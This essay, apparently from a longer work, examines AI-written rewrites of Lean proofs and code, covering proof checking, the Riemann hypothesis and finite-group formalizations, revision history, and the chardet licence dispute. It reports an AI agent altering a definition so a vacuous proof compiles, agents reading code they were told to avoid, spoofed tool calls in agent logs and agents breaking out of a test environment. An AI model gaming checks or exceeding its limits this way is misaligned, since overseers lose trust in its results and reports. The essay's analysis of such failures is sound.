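The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to make these checks. One command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used in earlier lemmas. An ordinary complete proof uses at most three standard axioms. For the other checks, someone writes the intended statement in a trusted file, and a tool named comparator builds the proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel again and checks that it proves that statement. Comparator's settings file also names the permitted axioms, according to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages. The manual recommends comparator for high-risk cases, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code.

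Comparator suits rewriting especially well because the old theorem statement can serve as the trusted statement. For a new theorem, somebody has to write that statement and get it right.

### One flipped inequality

Here is a small piece of Lean about prime numbers. The symbol ∣ means "divides", ¬ means "not", ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there is".

```lean
-- original
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
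  2 ≤ n ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < n → ¬ d ∣ n

theorem exists_larger_prime (n : Nat) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ IsPrime p := by
  -- Euclid's argument goes here
```

The file defines a prime as a number that is at least 2 and has no divisor strictly between 1 and itself. The theorem is Euclid's result that for every number there is a larger prime. Suppose an AI system reverses one inequality while tidying the file.

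```lean
-- rewritten
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  2 ≤ n ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → n < d → ¬ d ∣ n

theorem exists_larger_prime (n : Nat) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ IsPrime p := by
  refine ⟨n + 2, by omega, by omega, ?_⟩
  intro d _ h hd
  have := Nat.le_of_dvd (by omega) hd
  omega
```

The new definition requires only that no number larger than *n* divides *n*, which is true of every positive number, so every number from 2 upwards, including 4, now counts as prime. The new proof then uses *n* + 2 as the prime larger than *n*.

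Lean correctly accepts this, because the proof does prove the theorem as now defined. The line stating the theorem is unchanged, and the list of axioms contains nothing unusual. The proof is also much shorter, which would look like success in a large clean-up.

Euclid's proof would probably have stopped compiling when the definition changed, and that failure would have been the only warning. An agent told to repair whatever fails would have removed that warning by writing these four lines.

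A test of the definition would help.

```lean
example : ¬ IsPrime 4 :=
  fun h => h.2 2 (by omega) (by omega) ⟨2, rfl⟩
```

This compiles with the original definition because 2 lies between 1 and 4 and divides 4. It fails with the new definition, under which 4 is "prime", and no agent can repair it without changing what it tests.

### Reading the statement

Misstatements are common even among people who know the mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and all *n* ≥ 3. The statement compiles but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

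This kind of mistake usually gets noticed because nobody can finish the proof. The reversed inequality is more dangerous because it made the theorem easier to prove.

Whether a person can check a statement depends on how much there is to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines to read for the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The main definition comes from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, which human experts review. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added that definition.

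Even that short definition has been revised. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function has a value everywhere, partly because Lean defines 1/0 as 0. Loeffler's first version did not exclude the point 1, and a clause excluding it was added after two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. Without that clause, the formal statement would be trivially false if Lean's value at 1 were zero. The value is about −0.977, so the clause makes no difference, which can be proved in Lean.

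The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. The statements about these functions came with the proof rather than from Mathlib, so fewer people had looked at them. Two of them would become false if one "less than" were changed to "less than or equal to", because the change would admit actual zeros.

Other statements depend on far more definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists the groups from which all finite groups are built, where a group is a mathematical description of symmetry. According to Xena, anyone reading its formal statement would have to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that fit no family. The definitions belong to Tau Ceti, a library in which AI systems write and review the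 code while people set the direction, according to Lean's website.

The post's best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it. This is good evidence against some mistakes. If one sporadic group were defined incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a definition that included too many groups would only weaken the theorem, which would still be provable.

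### Errors in the kernel

All of this assumes the kernel works, and in July 2026 it had a serious bug. Ramana Kumar, with help from AI, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The developers pushed a fix one hour after someone reduced the problem to a small example, according to their report, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that a malicious program could have used the bug to "prove" anything, even under comparator, although nanoda, an independent checker, did not have the same bug.

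AI systems had become good at finding such bugs, and several turned up in Lean's checkers that summer. In response, Lean's developers encouraged people to write more independent checkers, of which there are now 36 (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner created one, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

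A kernel bug also matters less for a rewrite than for a new result. If the old proof was valid and the statement hasn't changed, the theorem is true even if the new proof is wrong. A team that kept the old proof can go back to it.

### How far AI can shorten proofs

AI-written proofs need rewriting more than most, because training rewards the systems that write them for proofs that compile, but not for brevity or clarity. ByteDance's Seed-Prover produced a 4,357-line proof of one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It has 16 times as many characters as the informal version.

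In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to shorten such proofs. The model generates many shorter versions of a proof, Lean checks them, and the system repeats the process on the shortest valid one. After eight rounds, the average length of 194 proofs from miniF2F, a set of competition problems, had fallen from 334 tokens to 75. The average for a set of 75 longer proofs, of Putnam competition problems, fell from 1,468 tokens to 811. One Putnam proof shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76.

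In one experiment with 64 attempts per proof, 37% of the model's attempts on miniF2F and 73% on the Putnam problems were invalid. These error rates would be terrible for refactoring code. Here an invalid attempt wasted only computing time, because Lean rejected it and the system kept the version it had. In the formula for silent errors, *p* is very high, but *d*, the share of wrong edits that the checks catch, is practically 1, so almost no wrong edits get through.

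The checker rejects every invalid proof and each attempt takes little compute, which also explains why resampling worked better than repair. When Gu and colleagues had another model fix the invalid attempts, the repaired proofs were often longer than the originals.

Competition problems are short and mostly self-contained, while a proof in a research project may depend on dozens of lemmas elsewhere in the project. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested both. Its system gives a general-purpose model relevant advice from a collection of 9,237 refactoring strategies. It shortened competition proofs by more than 70%, but research code by only a little over 20%. Part of this difference may be that people had already tidied the research code.

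A shorter proof isn't necessarily faster to check or easier to understand. Lu and colleagues found only a weak relationship between proof length and compilation time, because one short tactic can set off a long search. A single powerful tactic can also replace a page of steps that showed why the theorem was true.

Fu and colleagues tried to make proofs clearer instead. Their system finds reusable arguments inside a long proof, turns them into separate, general lemmas, and rewrites the proof to use them. An AI judge scored the results for structure, readability and similar qualities.

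| Proofs | Measure | Claude Code with refactoring instructions | Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 96 from PutnamBench | Average quality score | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| | Words removed | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| 12 from Putnam 2025 | Average quality score | 3.96 | 4.27 |
| | Words removed | 8.3% | 4.5% |

Lean can guarantee that a rewritten proof is still valid, but not that people will find it easier to read. On the Putnam 2025 problems, Proof-Refactor removed fewer words than the method it was compared with but scored higher. These scores call for some caution, because people who compared the two versions of 28 proofs agreed with the judge's preference 75% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%.

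### The Riemann hypothesis, from 17 million lines to 76,000

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one file had any comments and that a powerful cloud server needed 21 hours to compile all the files.

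The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled it, two tools had confirmed that its theorem was Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers, including con-leche, had accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files the proof relies on were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. This rules out the trick in the prime number example, at least for definitions in Mathlib.

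One project tried to shrink the proof by deleting code that the final theorem never used, but this would have saved only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The main argument made up just 6.6% of the proof, and the rest built mathematical tools that Mathlib lacked. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, records that volunteers in a separate effort had cut the proof from 17.5 to 13.7 million lines by 26 November.

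By then a complete rewrite had overtaken them. Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released it on 25 November. He, several colleagues and Claude had rebuilt the whole development in a few days of intense work instead of pruning it. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, or about 113,000 with comments and blank lines. An ordinary 12-core computer can compile it in one to two hours if Mathlib is already built.

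There is also a readable edition, with explanations and a guide to the files, that has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact one. The people who knew this proof best apparently did not think the shortest version was the best one for readers.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports checks on both the original and the compact edition. By 26 November, all 794 modules of the compact edition had compiled, its theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and comparator had confirmed the statements. Six kernels accepted the proof after a five-hour run. Rubinstein's computers did not allow comparator's isolation feature, but Sutherland's did, and he got the same result.

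People could trust a rewritten proof over 200 times shorter than the original about a day after its release, without reading it. Bun's developers spent 98 days between merging their port and releasing a stable version, and regressions still turned up afterwards. AI did most of the writing in both cases, and the difference came from how the work was checked.

A small gap remains because the rewrite uses a newer version of Mathlib than the original. The file of statements is identical in both, but it uses names that Mathlib defines. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland compared the two Mathlib versions and found the top-level definitions the same but some lower ones different. He wrote that "we have not checked formally that the two versions are equivalent". It would be very surprising if zeta had changed its meaning between two releases of a library that experts review, and the new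 theorem is itself a correct statement of the hypothesis. But *E* changed, so nobody has shown formally that the rewrite proves the same theorem as the original.

Artificial Wasteland did test this a little. The page proves 32 small theorems that, like the test that 4 is not prime, check what each clause of the statements does. All 32 compile with both versions.

Progress slowed after the rewrite. By the morning of 27 November volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further pull requests, but the readable edition was still about 480,000 lines long, and the number of declarations the final theorem needs had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks that small edits were no longer achieving much and that the next big reduction needs a new mathematical idea. Two days is a short time to judge by, though the volunteers' trimming before the rewrite had also been slower than the rewrite.

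Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it, a mismatch Tao described between verifying and digesting. Rubinstein has been writing an account for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page version of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others stated in classical terms, but does not prove any of them outright.

### Old errors in the classification of finite simple groups

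Rewriting a proof in Lean can also uncover mistakes missed for decades. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups in more than 500 articles, and revising it took them a long time. Daniel Gorenstein declared it complete in 1983, but an important gap remained. Mathematicians filled it only in 2004, with a proof of 1,221 pages, as 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) recounts.

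Axiom's agents, directed by its engineers and mathematicians, formalized the same material in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the result is about 43.1 million lines of Lean, or nearly 3,000 for each page of the original. Most of the errors that the formalization exposed in the published arguments were minor, but 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) counts 34 serious errors in reasoning.

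The most important error was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. A 1986 paper claimed that particular constructions never led outside a certain collection of groups, but the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the classification, worked with Axiom on a new result to replace this step, using a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, describes the theorem as true but the original proof as wrong.

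Experts had relied on this proof for nearly 40 years. It is unclear how many people had checked that step, but a reader of a long paper usually checks whether each claim is plausible, and this one was. Lean requires a proof however plausible the claim is, so an agent trying to formalise the step would have kept failing until somebody asked whether the claim was true.

Comparing 24 days with several decades is a little unfair to the mathematicians, who had to find the proof that Axiom's agents were given. Much of the human revision also aimed to make the argument shorter and easier to understand, whereas the agents kept to the original version and produced something that no one will read from start to finish. But the formal rewrite was far more thorough at finding errors. It is one of the clearest cases of a large AI revision removing old mistakes, and the kernel limited any new ones to the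 definitions and the final statement.

But the original papers haven't changed. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues publish a list of errata and a paper about the flawed argument. A reader who opens the 1986 article without consulting these will still find the false claim.

### Papers that come with Lean code

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model. It has since withdrawn three, none of which came with Lean code, because of a sign error. Lean's kernel would catch a wrong sign as long as the formal proof included the step that contains it.

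A proof checker does not always make it safe to rewrite a proof, because the checked code may not cover the paper's main theorem. Xena found that of the 290 results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The conjecture may well be proved too, but Lean has checked only the corollary. A sign error in the rest of the manuscript could survive, even though a reader would see "checked in Lean" next to it.

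The three withdrawals don't show how much Lean code reduces errors, because very few mistakes are known and people may have checked some papers more closely than others.

A formal proof can also prove the right theorem by a different route from the published proof. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares Anthropic's AI-written proof with the papers it is based on. Some of the Lean proof's intermediate results are narrower than the published ones, covering only the special curves that the proof needs, and others use different definitions. Asher found no mathematical errors in the papers or the code. But someone who cites the Lean code as confirmation of one of those papers could be citing a weaker result.

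Revision widens such gaps between a paper's text and its formal proof. If an AI system rewrites a paper to make it clearer and changes a result about some curves into one about all curves, the Lean file beside it will still compile, so the proof checker doesn't protect the text from the errors that affect other documents. A gap can also exist before any revision, as in the earlier case where Aristotle silently replaced ChatGPT's faulty map in the formal proof.

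### Keeping proofs working

A Lean proof can stop compiling even if nobody edits it. Lean and Mathlib change almost weekly, and contributors rename lemmas, reorganise files and improve definitions. A project that uses Mathlib must specify exactly which versions of Lean and the library it needs, then either stay on those versions or keep repairing its proofs.

AI models make this worse because their training ends before the latest release, so they often use lemmas that no longer exist. Lu and colleagues dealt with this by recording which Lean versions each of their refactoring strategies works with. Their refactored miniF2F proofs also compiled on more of the later versions than the originals did, possibly because shorter proofs rely on fewer things that can change.

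When Mathlib's contributors rename a lemma, they normally deprecate the old name and keep it for some months, so anyone who uses it gets a warning instead of an error. This takes effort for every renamed lemma, and a project that skips several months of updates can still find that the old names are gone.

AI is well suited to repairs of this kind because the kernel checks the repaired proofs. But moving to a new version is the most common way for *E* to change. If Mathlib's contributors have changed a definition, a theorem that uses it can keep its name and wording but mean something slightly different, and an agent that gets everything to compile again may not report the change.

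Mathlib's main protection is that people review each change before it goes in. Even when a proof compiles, reviewers ask whether its definitions are the right ones, whether its lemmas are as general as they should be, and whether the library already has them. Fu and colleagues note that AI-written proofs often do badly on these points, because they tend to bury reusable arguments in long proofs and invent definitions for a single problem when the library already has suitable ones. Reviewers can skim a proof that the kernel has checked, but they have to read the definitions.

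## What is lost when a rewrite breaks the revision history, and can it be replaced?

Someone tidying the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis might well delete the clause that excludes the point 1, because it makes no difference to the theorem. They would probably keep it if they could find out that two mathematicians had asked for it, and why.

People look things up in the revision history, the ordered record of all changes to a piece of work. A rewrite can cut that record off or make it useless, even if every line of the new version is correct.

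### Four uses of a revision history

One use of a revision history is to find out when a fault was introduced. Debian could tell its users which keys to replace because its records showed which package first contained the faulty random number generator.

The history can also show why a line exists. A line that looks pointless may prevent a repeat of a crash that happened once, years ago, and the commit message may be the only record of the reason.

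The revision history also shows who made each change. *Debugging*, part of the manual for Git, the most widely used version-control system, recommends looking up a line's author to find out whom to ask about it. In a hospital or a drug company, the same name may show who is accountable for a change.

Lastly, a revision history is evidence of where a line or passage came from. This matters for credit and copyright, because the licence on old code can restrict what people may do with a modified version.

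### What an audit trail must keep

An audit trail is a record that lets an outsider establish who changed what, when and why. A US rule on electronic records in food and drug regulation, 21 CFR 11.10, contains one of the most exact legal statements of what an audit trail must include. The table compares clause (e) of the rule, whose official wording is in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, with an ordinary Git repository.

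| Clause (e) | Ordinary Git repository |
|---|---|
| A computer generates the trail, which is secure and time-stamped | Git generates it, but takes the time from the author's own computer |
| It independently records when people create, modify or delete records | Authors can set the name and date themselves |
| Changes do not obscure earlier information | Old versions remain, unless somebody with permission replaces the history |
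| The trail lasts at least as long as the record it describes | This is up to the owner |
| The agency can review and copy it | The owner can allow this |

Gabriel Buta complains on a pharmaceutical engineering society's blog that many companies reduce this clause to logging who changed what and when. Buta considers the word "secure" and the ban on obscuring earlier information the clause's most important parts.

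Clause (e) does not require reasons for changes. Clause (j) requires policies that hold people responsible for what they do under their electronic signatures. The rule doesn't apply to source code in general. If it did, a company could replace a million lines in one signed and dated commit, keep the old version, and comply with both clauses, even if nobody could say why any of the new lines was there.

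### One line before and after a rewrite

In an invented example, a shop uses a function to read its suppliers' price lists. The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of the function.

```text
$ git blame prices.py
41d0c2e7 (Lena Roth   2018-05-02 1) def read_price(text):
9b3f6a10 (Omar Haddad 2019-11-21 2)     text = text.replace("\u00a0", "")
41d0c2e7 (Lena Roth   2018-05-02 3)     return float(text)
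```

The second line removes an unusual kind of space and looks unnecessary. A programmer who wonders about it can read the message of commit 9b3f6a10.

```text
Remove non-breaking spaces from prices

A French supplier writes 1200 as "1 200", with a non-breaking
space in the middle, and the import crashed. Fixes #412.
```

In 2026 Lena Roth asks a coding agent to rewrite the whole program, and commits the result in one go.

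```text
$ git blame prices.py
e05c77d2 (Lena Roth   2026-09-14 1) def read_price(text: str) -> Decimal:
e05c77d2 (Lena Roth   2026-09-14 2)     """Convert a price from text to a number."""
e05c77d2 (Lena Roth   2026-09-14 3)     return Decimal(text.strip())
```

The new function removes spaces only from the start and end of the text, so the French price list crashes the import again. Git now traces every line to the same commit, with the message "Rewrite importer", and names Lena Roth as the author of a function she may never have read.

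The other standard tool is `git bisect`, which finds the commit that introduced a fault. The programmer names a version that works and one that doesn't, tests the version halfway between them, and repeats this on the half that must contain the fault. In an example in Git's manual, three tests are enough for about 12 commits. A thousand commits would take about ten tests, which a script can run.

If Roth had deleted Haddad's line in an ordinary commit, `git bisect` would have led to a change of a few lines. After the rewrite, it stops at e05c77d2, which might change 40,000 lines, so the programmer learns only that the rewrite caused the crash.

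If the agent had split the same change into 400 commits of 100 lines, each leaving a program that runs, at most nine tests would narrow the search to 100 lines. A refactoring is easier to split this way than a port, because a half-ported program often doesn't run.

Git can also trace some lines back past a large commit. The `-C` option finds lines that somebody copied from another file, such as when they split a long file into several, but it needs the text to survive, and most lines do not survive a rewrite. Another option ignores a chosen commit and attributes its lines to whichever earlier commit changed them or nearby lines. Rhoden, the Google developer who submitted this option, warned that the result may be wrong even when Git finds a matching line. In his example, Git attributes part of one function to the commit that added a different function.

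Neither option would show Haddad's fix, because `git blame` can annotate only lines that still exist. The programmer can still run the command on the version from just before the rewrite, but has to guess which old file and line to look at.

### Cut off, too large or never written down

In this example, the old commits still exist, but nothing connects them to the new lines. The break is worse when the new version starts in a separate repository that contains none of the old commits. People can partly restore the connection by matching old code to new by hand, which is easier after a faithful port than after a redesign.

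A complete history can also be too large to read. Bun's port produced thousands of commits, about one every two minutes. For much of that time the program did not compile, so `git bisect` would have had no working build to test.

The loss is hardest to repair when nobody records the reasons for a change. *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now make many design decisions in conversation with an agent. The agent suggests several plans, the developer replies "Go with the first option", and the agent edits the code. The commit stores the code, but the options and the reasons for choosing one stay in that developer's chat history, where colleagues can't see them.

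Committing more often isn't an easy fix for developers. For *Choose Your Own Adventure*, Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed eight people who program with AI. One tried to commit after each of the AI's changes, but found it "annoying" and often forgot. Another sometimes had to undo everything since the last commit and lost working code.

Human programmers also write useless commit messages, but their colleagues can usually ask them what they meant. A new agent session has no memory of the session that wrote a line, so when asked why the line exists, it can only infer a reason from the code.

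### The chardet dispute

In March 2026, the lack of a link to earlier code became the main argument for changing the licence of Chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses. People download it more than 130 million times a month. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting code from Mozilla, and he released it under the LGPL, which requires anyone who publishes a modified version to keep it under the same terms.

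Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. Python's developers considered adding it to the language's standard library in 2015, but its LGPL license ruled that out. Chardet's design had also reached a limit, because each language he added made it slower.

In late February 2026 Blanchard wrote a list of requirements and had Claude build a new version in an empty repository. He told Claude not to look at the existing chardet code or use any other code under the LGPL. The work took five days. Version 7.0 was 41 times as fast and more accurate on the project's tests. He released it under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code.

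Pilgrim, who had withdrawn from the public internet in 2011, returned within days to object. Corbet (2026) quotes both sides in *The relicensing of chardet*. Pilgrim wrote that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. He considered it irrelevant that they called the new version a complete rewrite, because they had had "ample exposure" to the old code. He also did not think that using "a fancy code generator" gave them any extra rights.

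Pilgrim complained that this was not a clean-room rewrite. In a clean room, one team studies the original program and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes the new program from the specification alone. Compaq copied part of IBM's personal computer this way in 1982. Blanchard admitted that he had not separated the two roles, but argued that a clean room is only a means of ensuring that the new code is independent, and that he could measure its independence directly.

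His main measurement came from JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and formatting. It found a maximum similarity of 1.3% between versions 7.0 and 6.0, while most earlier releases had a maximum similarity of over 80% to the previous release. The maximum is more informative than the average here, because version 6.0 had an average similarity of only 3.3% to its predecessor even though it reused the old detection code unchanged. It had added a lot of new training code, which lowered the average. A second tool compared individual files in 7.0 and 6.0. The closest match was 59%, for a three-line startup file like those in other Python packages, and the next closest was 25%.

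He also reported that `git blame` attributed none of the new version's 3,931 lines to Pilgrim, even with its most aggressive search for copied text. This makes extensive word-for-word copying unlikely. But the command shows who committed a line, not who or what wrote it, so it attributed all 3,931 lines to Blanchard, who by his own account had Claude generate the code.

Corbet explains why low similarity doesn't prove that a rewrite is independent of the original. An AI translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different language, would have low similarity to the original, but most people would still say it was derived from it. Blanchard's later comparison of the designs is better evidence. The old version ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each keeping a running score. The new one passes the text through 12 steps in sequence, each of which either gives an answer or narrows the list of candidates.

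### What the chardet transcripts could settle

Blanchard first wrote that the rewrite had begun with no access to the old source tree. But Claude's detailed plan was public, and Willison noticed that Claude had consulted one of the old files (*Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, 2026). Blanchard later published the transcript of every session, with a log of each time Claude had seen or tried to see the old code.

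| Date | What Claude saw | Whose idea it was |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Nothing, because Blanchard refused permission to search the old repository | Claude's |
| 25 February | A file that groups encodings by era | Blanchard's |
| 25 February | A training script and a table of languages | Blanchard's |
| 26 February | The names and settings of the old functions | Claude's, for a speed comparison that Blanchard had requested |
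| 27 February | All 567 lines of the main detector file | Claude's |

In the last and most serious event, helper instances of Claude decided to read the old source to see how its settings worked, because Blanchard had asked for the new version to accept them. The transcripts and commits together show that Claude had written and committed the whole detection engine two days earlier. The finished code could not have shown this order, and Blanchard's memory was not a reliable substitute because his first account had been wrong.

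Blanchard points out that `git blame` attributes 510 of that file's 567 lines to him and only 32 to Pilgrim. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because `git blame` lists whoever last edited a line, even if the idea is much older. Blanchard himself says that the file contains design patterns from Mozilla's original.

The transcripts can't show what Claude remembered from its training. When Blanchard asked it to describe chardet without looking anything up, it explained the internal design in detail but made some mistakes, such as inventing names for states that have none in the real code. Claude could therefore have drawn on the old design in any session. The transcripts also can't show what Blanchard remembered from maintaining the library for more than a decade.

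They also cannot settle the legal question. Willison quotes Richard Fontana, who helped write the current version of the LGPL and saw no basis for requiring that licence here, because nobody had identified any protected material that survived the rewrite. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker thinks this is probably the right analysis of the copyright issue, and suggests that the argument continued because it was also about what open-source developers expect of each other. Blanchard later switched to an even more permissive licence, which avoids the question of whether anyone can own the copyright in AI-generated code. When he wrote his account, no court had ruled on an AI rewrite of this kind.

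Much of the anger was about the name. Blanchard kept the name chardet so that existing users would get the faster version automatically. But he was presenting the new program as the next release of chardet while arguing, for licensing purposes, that it was a separate work. Corbet thinks far fewer people would have objected to the same code under a new name.

People who rely on such licences worry about the precedent, since anyone could now try to remove one in the same way, and Blanchard calls this concern legitimate. His records at least narrowed the dispute about what Claude had seen to a few files. Few AI rewrites leave records this good, and several research groups are now trying to make such records routine.

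### Linking lines to prompts

Tracybot, the tool built by Albu and colleagues, saves the conversation behind each change an agent makes. A developer can click on a line to read the prompt that produced it, the planning that came before, and the agent's replies. If several conversations have changed the same line, the older ones remain available. The tool stores all this in hidden parts of the Git repository, so the ordinary history looks the same.

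It sometimes has to guess which prompts belong together. With Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, it treats up to five earlier prompts that changed no files as planning. If a developer asks an unrelated question just before requesting a change, the record can include that question as part of the reason for the change.

Some competing tools show only a summary of the session. Albu and colleagues keep the full text because a summary leaves out the options the developer rejected. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2026) proposes that every commit come with a readable log of the exchanges with the AI.

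The evidence for Tracybot is thin. Seven people saw a demonstration of an early version, and 24 others, most with two years' experience or less, later judged screenshots. Of those 24, 21 rated the way it represents the developer's intent favourably. Neither group used the tool, so it is still unknown whether it helps people find faults or understand code.

Participants worried about storage in large repositories, and about managers using the records to monitor developers. They also thought that labeling each line as either human or AI was too simplistic, since people often edit what an agent writes. By default, Tracybot keeps the AI label if the edited code is similar enough to the original.

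Exarhakos and colleagues tested a related tool, EvoGraph, which displays prompts and code changes as a branching graph so that a developer can return to an earlier point and try something else. Twenty people each did two programming tasks, one with EvoGraph and one with an ordinary AI assistant. They said EvoGraph made it easier to track the AI's changes and took less mental effort. These are opinions about work they had just done themselves, and understanding somebody else's code years later would be a harder test of the tool.

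The developers whom Exarhakos and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about whether AI conversations would help them review a colleague's code. One thought the conversations would show which sections needed a closer look. Another did not care how the author had prompted the AI as long as the code worked and looked good.

A saved prompt is strong evidence of what somebody asked for. If Lena Roth had told the agent to "remove anything unnecessary", her prompt would largely explain why Haddad's line disappeared. It would be weaker evidence of why she wanted the change, and it could not show why the agent considered that line unnecessary. Tracybot can turn a conversation into a formal record of a design decision, but it sensibly leaves the section on reasons for a person to fill in.

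### Storing the test that failed

*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI model writes a program and the same model or another writes tests for it. Whenever a test fails and the coding model changes a piece of code, the system stores the test, the error message and the model's explanation next to that piece. It never overwrites an earlier entry.

The test used old models on 30 small tasks, each a single file, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 20 of the tasks, and 21% of its pieces of code had a recorded reason for a change, compared with 30% for both Grok-3-beta and DeepSeek-V3. These percentages don't measure how useful the records are, because a model that makes more mistakes needs more repairs and so leaves a longer history.

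The databases were small, typically around 50 kilobytes. But Gemini's explanations were long, so its stored history was more than five times as long as the code. Storage is cheap, but for a large program, anyone looking for the relevant explanation would have to search several times as much text as the program itself.

The explanations can also be wrong. One of the paper's examples contains a loop like this one, which goes through a table of Roman numerals from largest to smallest.

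```python
for value, symbol in table:
    while n >= value:
        result += symbol
        n -= value
```

The loop correctly turns 3999 into MMMCMXCIX, but according to the explanation beside it, the loop fails for 3999 and the condition should be `n > 0`. That change would turn 3999 into MMMM. Alssadi and colleagues say that their examples are illustrative rather than exact, so the model's real explanation may have been better. But a later programmer who followed such a note would break working code.

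Some of the AI-written tests were wrong too. One required the program to print 0 when asked for zero Fibonacci numbers, but it should have printed nothing.

A stored test still has an advantage over a stored explanation, because people can check it. They can remove the piece of code and run the test again. If the test fails, the code is needed to pass it, whether or not the model's explanation is correct. They then only have to judge whether the test is right.

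### Signing the record

Prompts and explanations are of little use as evidence if someone can edit them unnoticed. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed record for every commit that an agent helps produce. Both work for JFrog, which sells systems for storing and distributing software.

While the agent works, a separate program logs its prompts, replies, written reasoning and tool use. When someone commits the code, the program computes a fingerprint of each log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. It then signs a statement that links the fingerprints to the commit and names an accountable owner. A company could block the release of any code without a valid statement. The agent can't access the logs or the signing key.

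This comes closer than the other tools to meeting 21 CFR 11.10(e), because the trail is computer-generated, time-stamped and independent of the person or agent doing the work. It also records who is responsible, though naming the people who reviewed the work is optional.

Kainan and Hershman describe the parts of such a system but do not report running one. A company would need a reliable program to collect the logs, a permanent store for them and a system to check the signatures. Complete logs can also contain personal data, which the company may later have to delete.

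They say a signature shows that a particular signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since. The record can still be incomplete or false, because the collecting program may have missed a session and an agent can put false statements in its own log. They cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. The reviewers found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

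In the chardet dispute, outsiders have to trust Blanchard that nobody edited the transcripts. Signed logs would have let them confirm this, but would not have shown what Claude had memorized.

### Requests written into a document

Documents need a record of reasons even more than code does, because people can't remove a sentence from a paragraph and run it to test the change. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) presents Reactant, which lets authors write requests to an AI agent directly in the text. An author who wants a shorter paragraph types `<@edit: shorten>` beside it. Reactant then saves the exact request, the document before and after the change, and a list of the words the agent added, deleted or transformed.

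The software checks this list against the two versions. If the agent claims to have corrected "recieved" to "received", both words must appear where it says they do, and the listed edits together must produce the new text exactly. But correcting a word can produce the same text as deleting it and writing a new one, so the link between an old phrase and its replacement remains the agent's own claim, as Xiao acknowledges.

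Three academics each made at least 100 requests to Reactant over four months. One found a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student and traced it to an instruction so vague that the agent had also changed another file. Xiao gathered such reports in informal conversations and did not compare Reactant with other ways of working, so the reports show that Reactant's records can be useful, but not how often.

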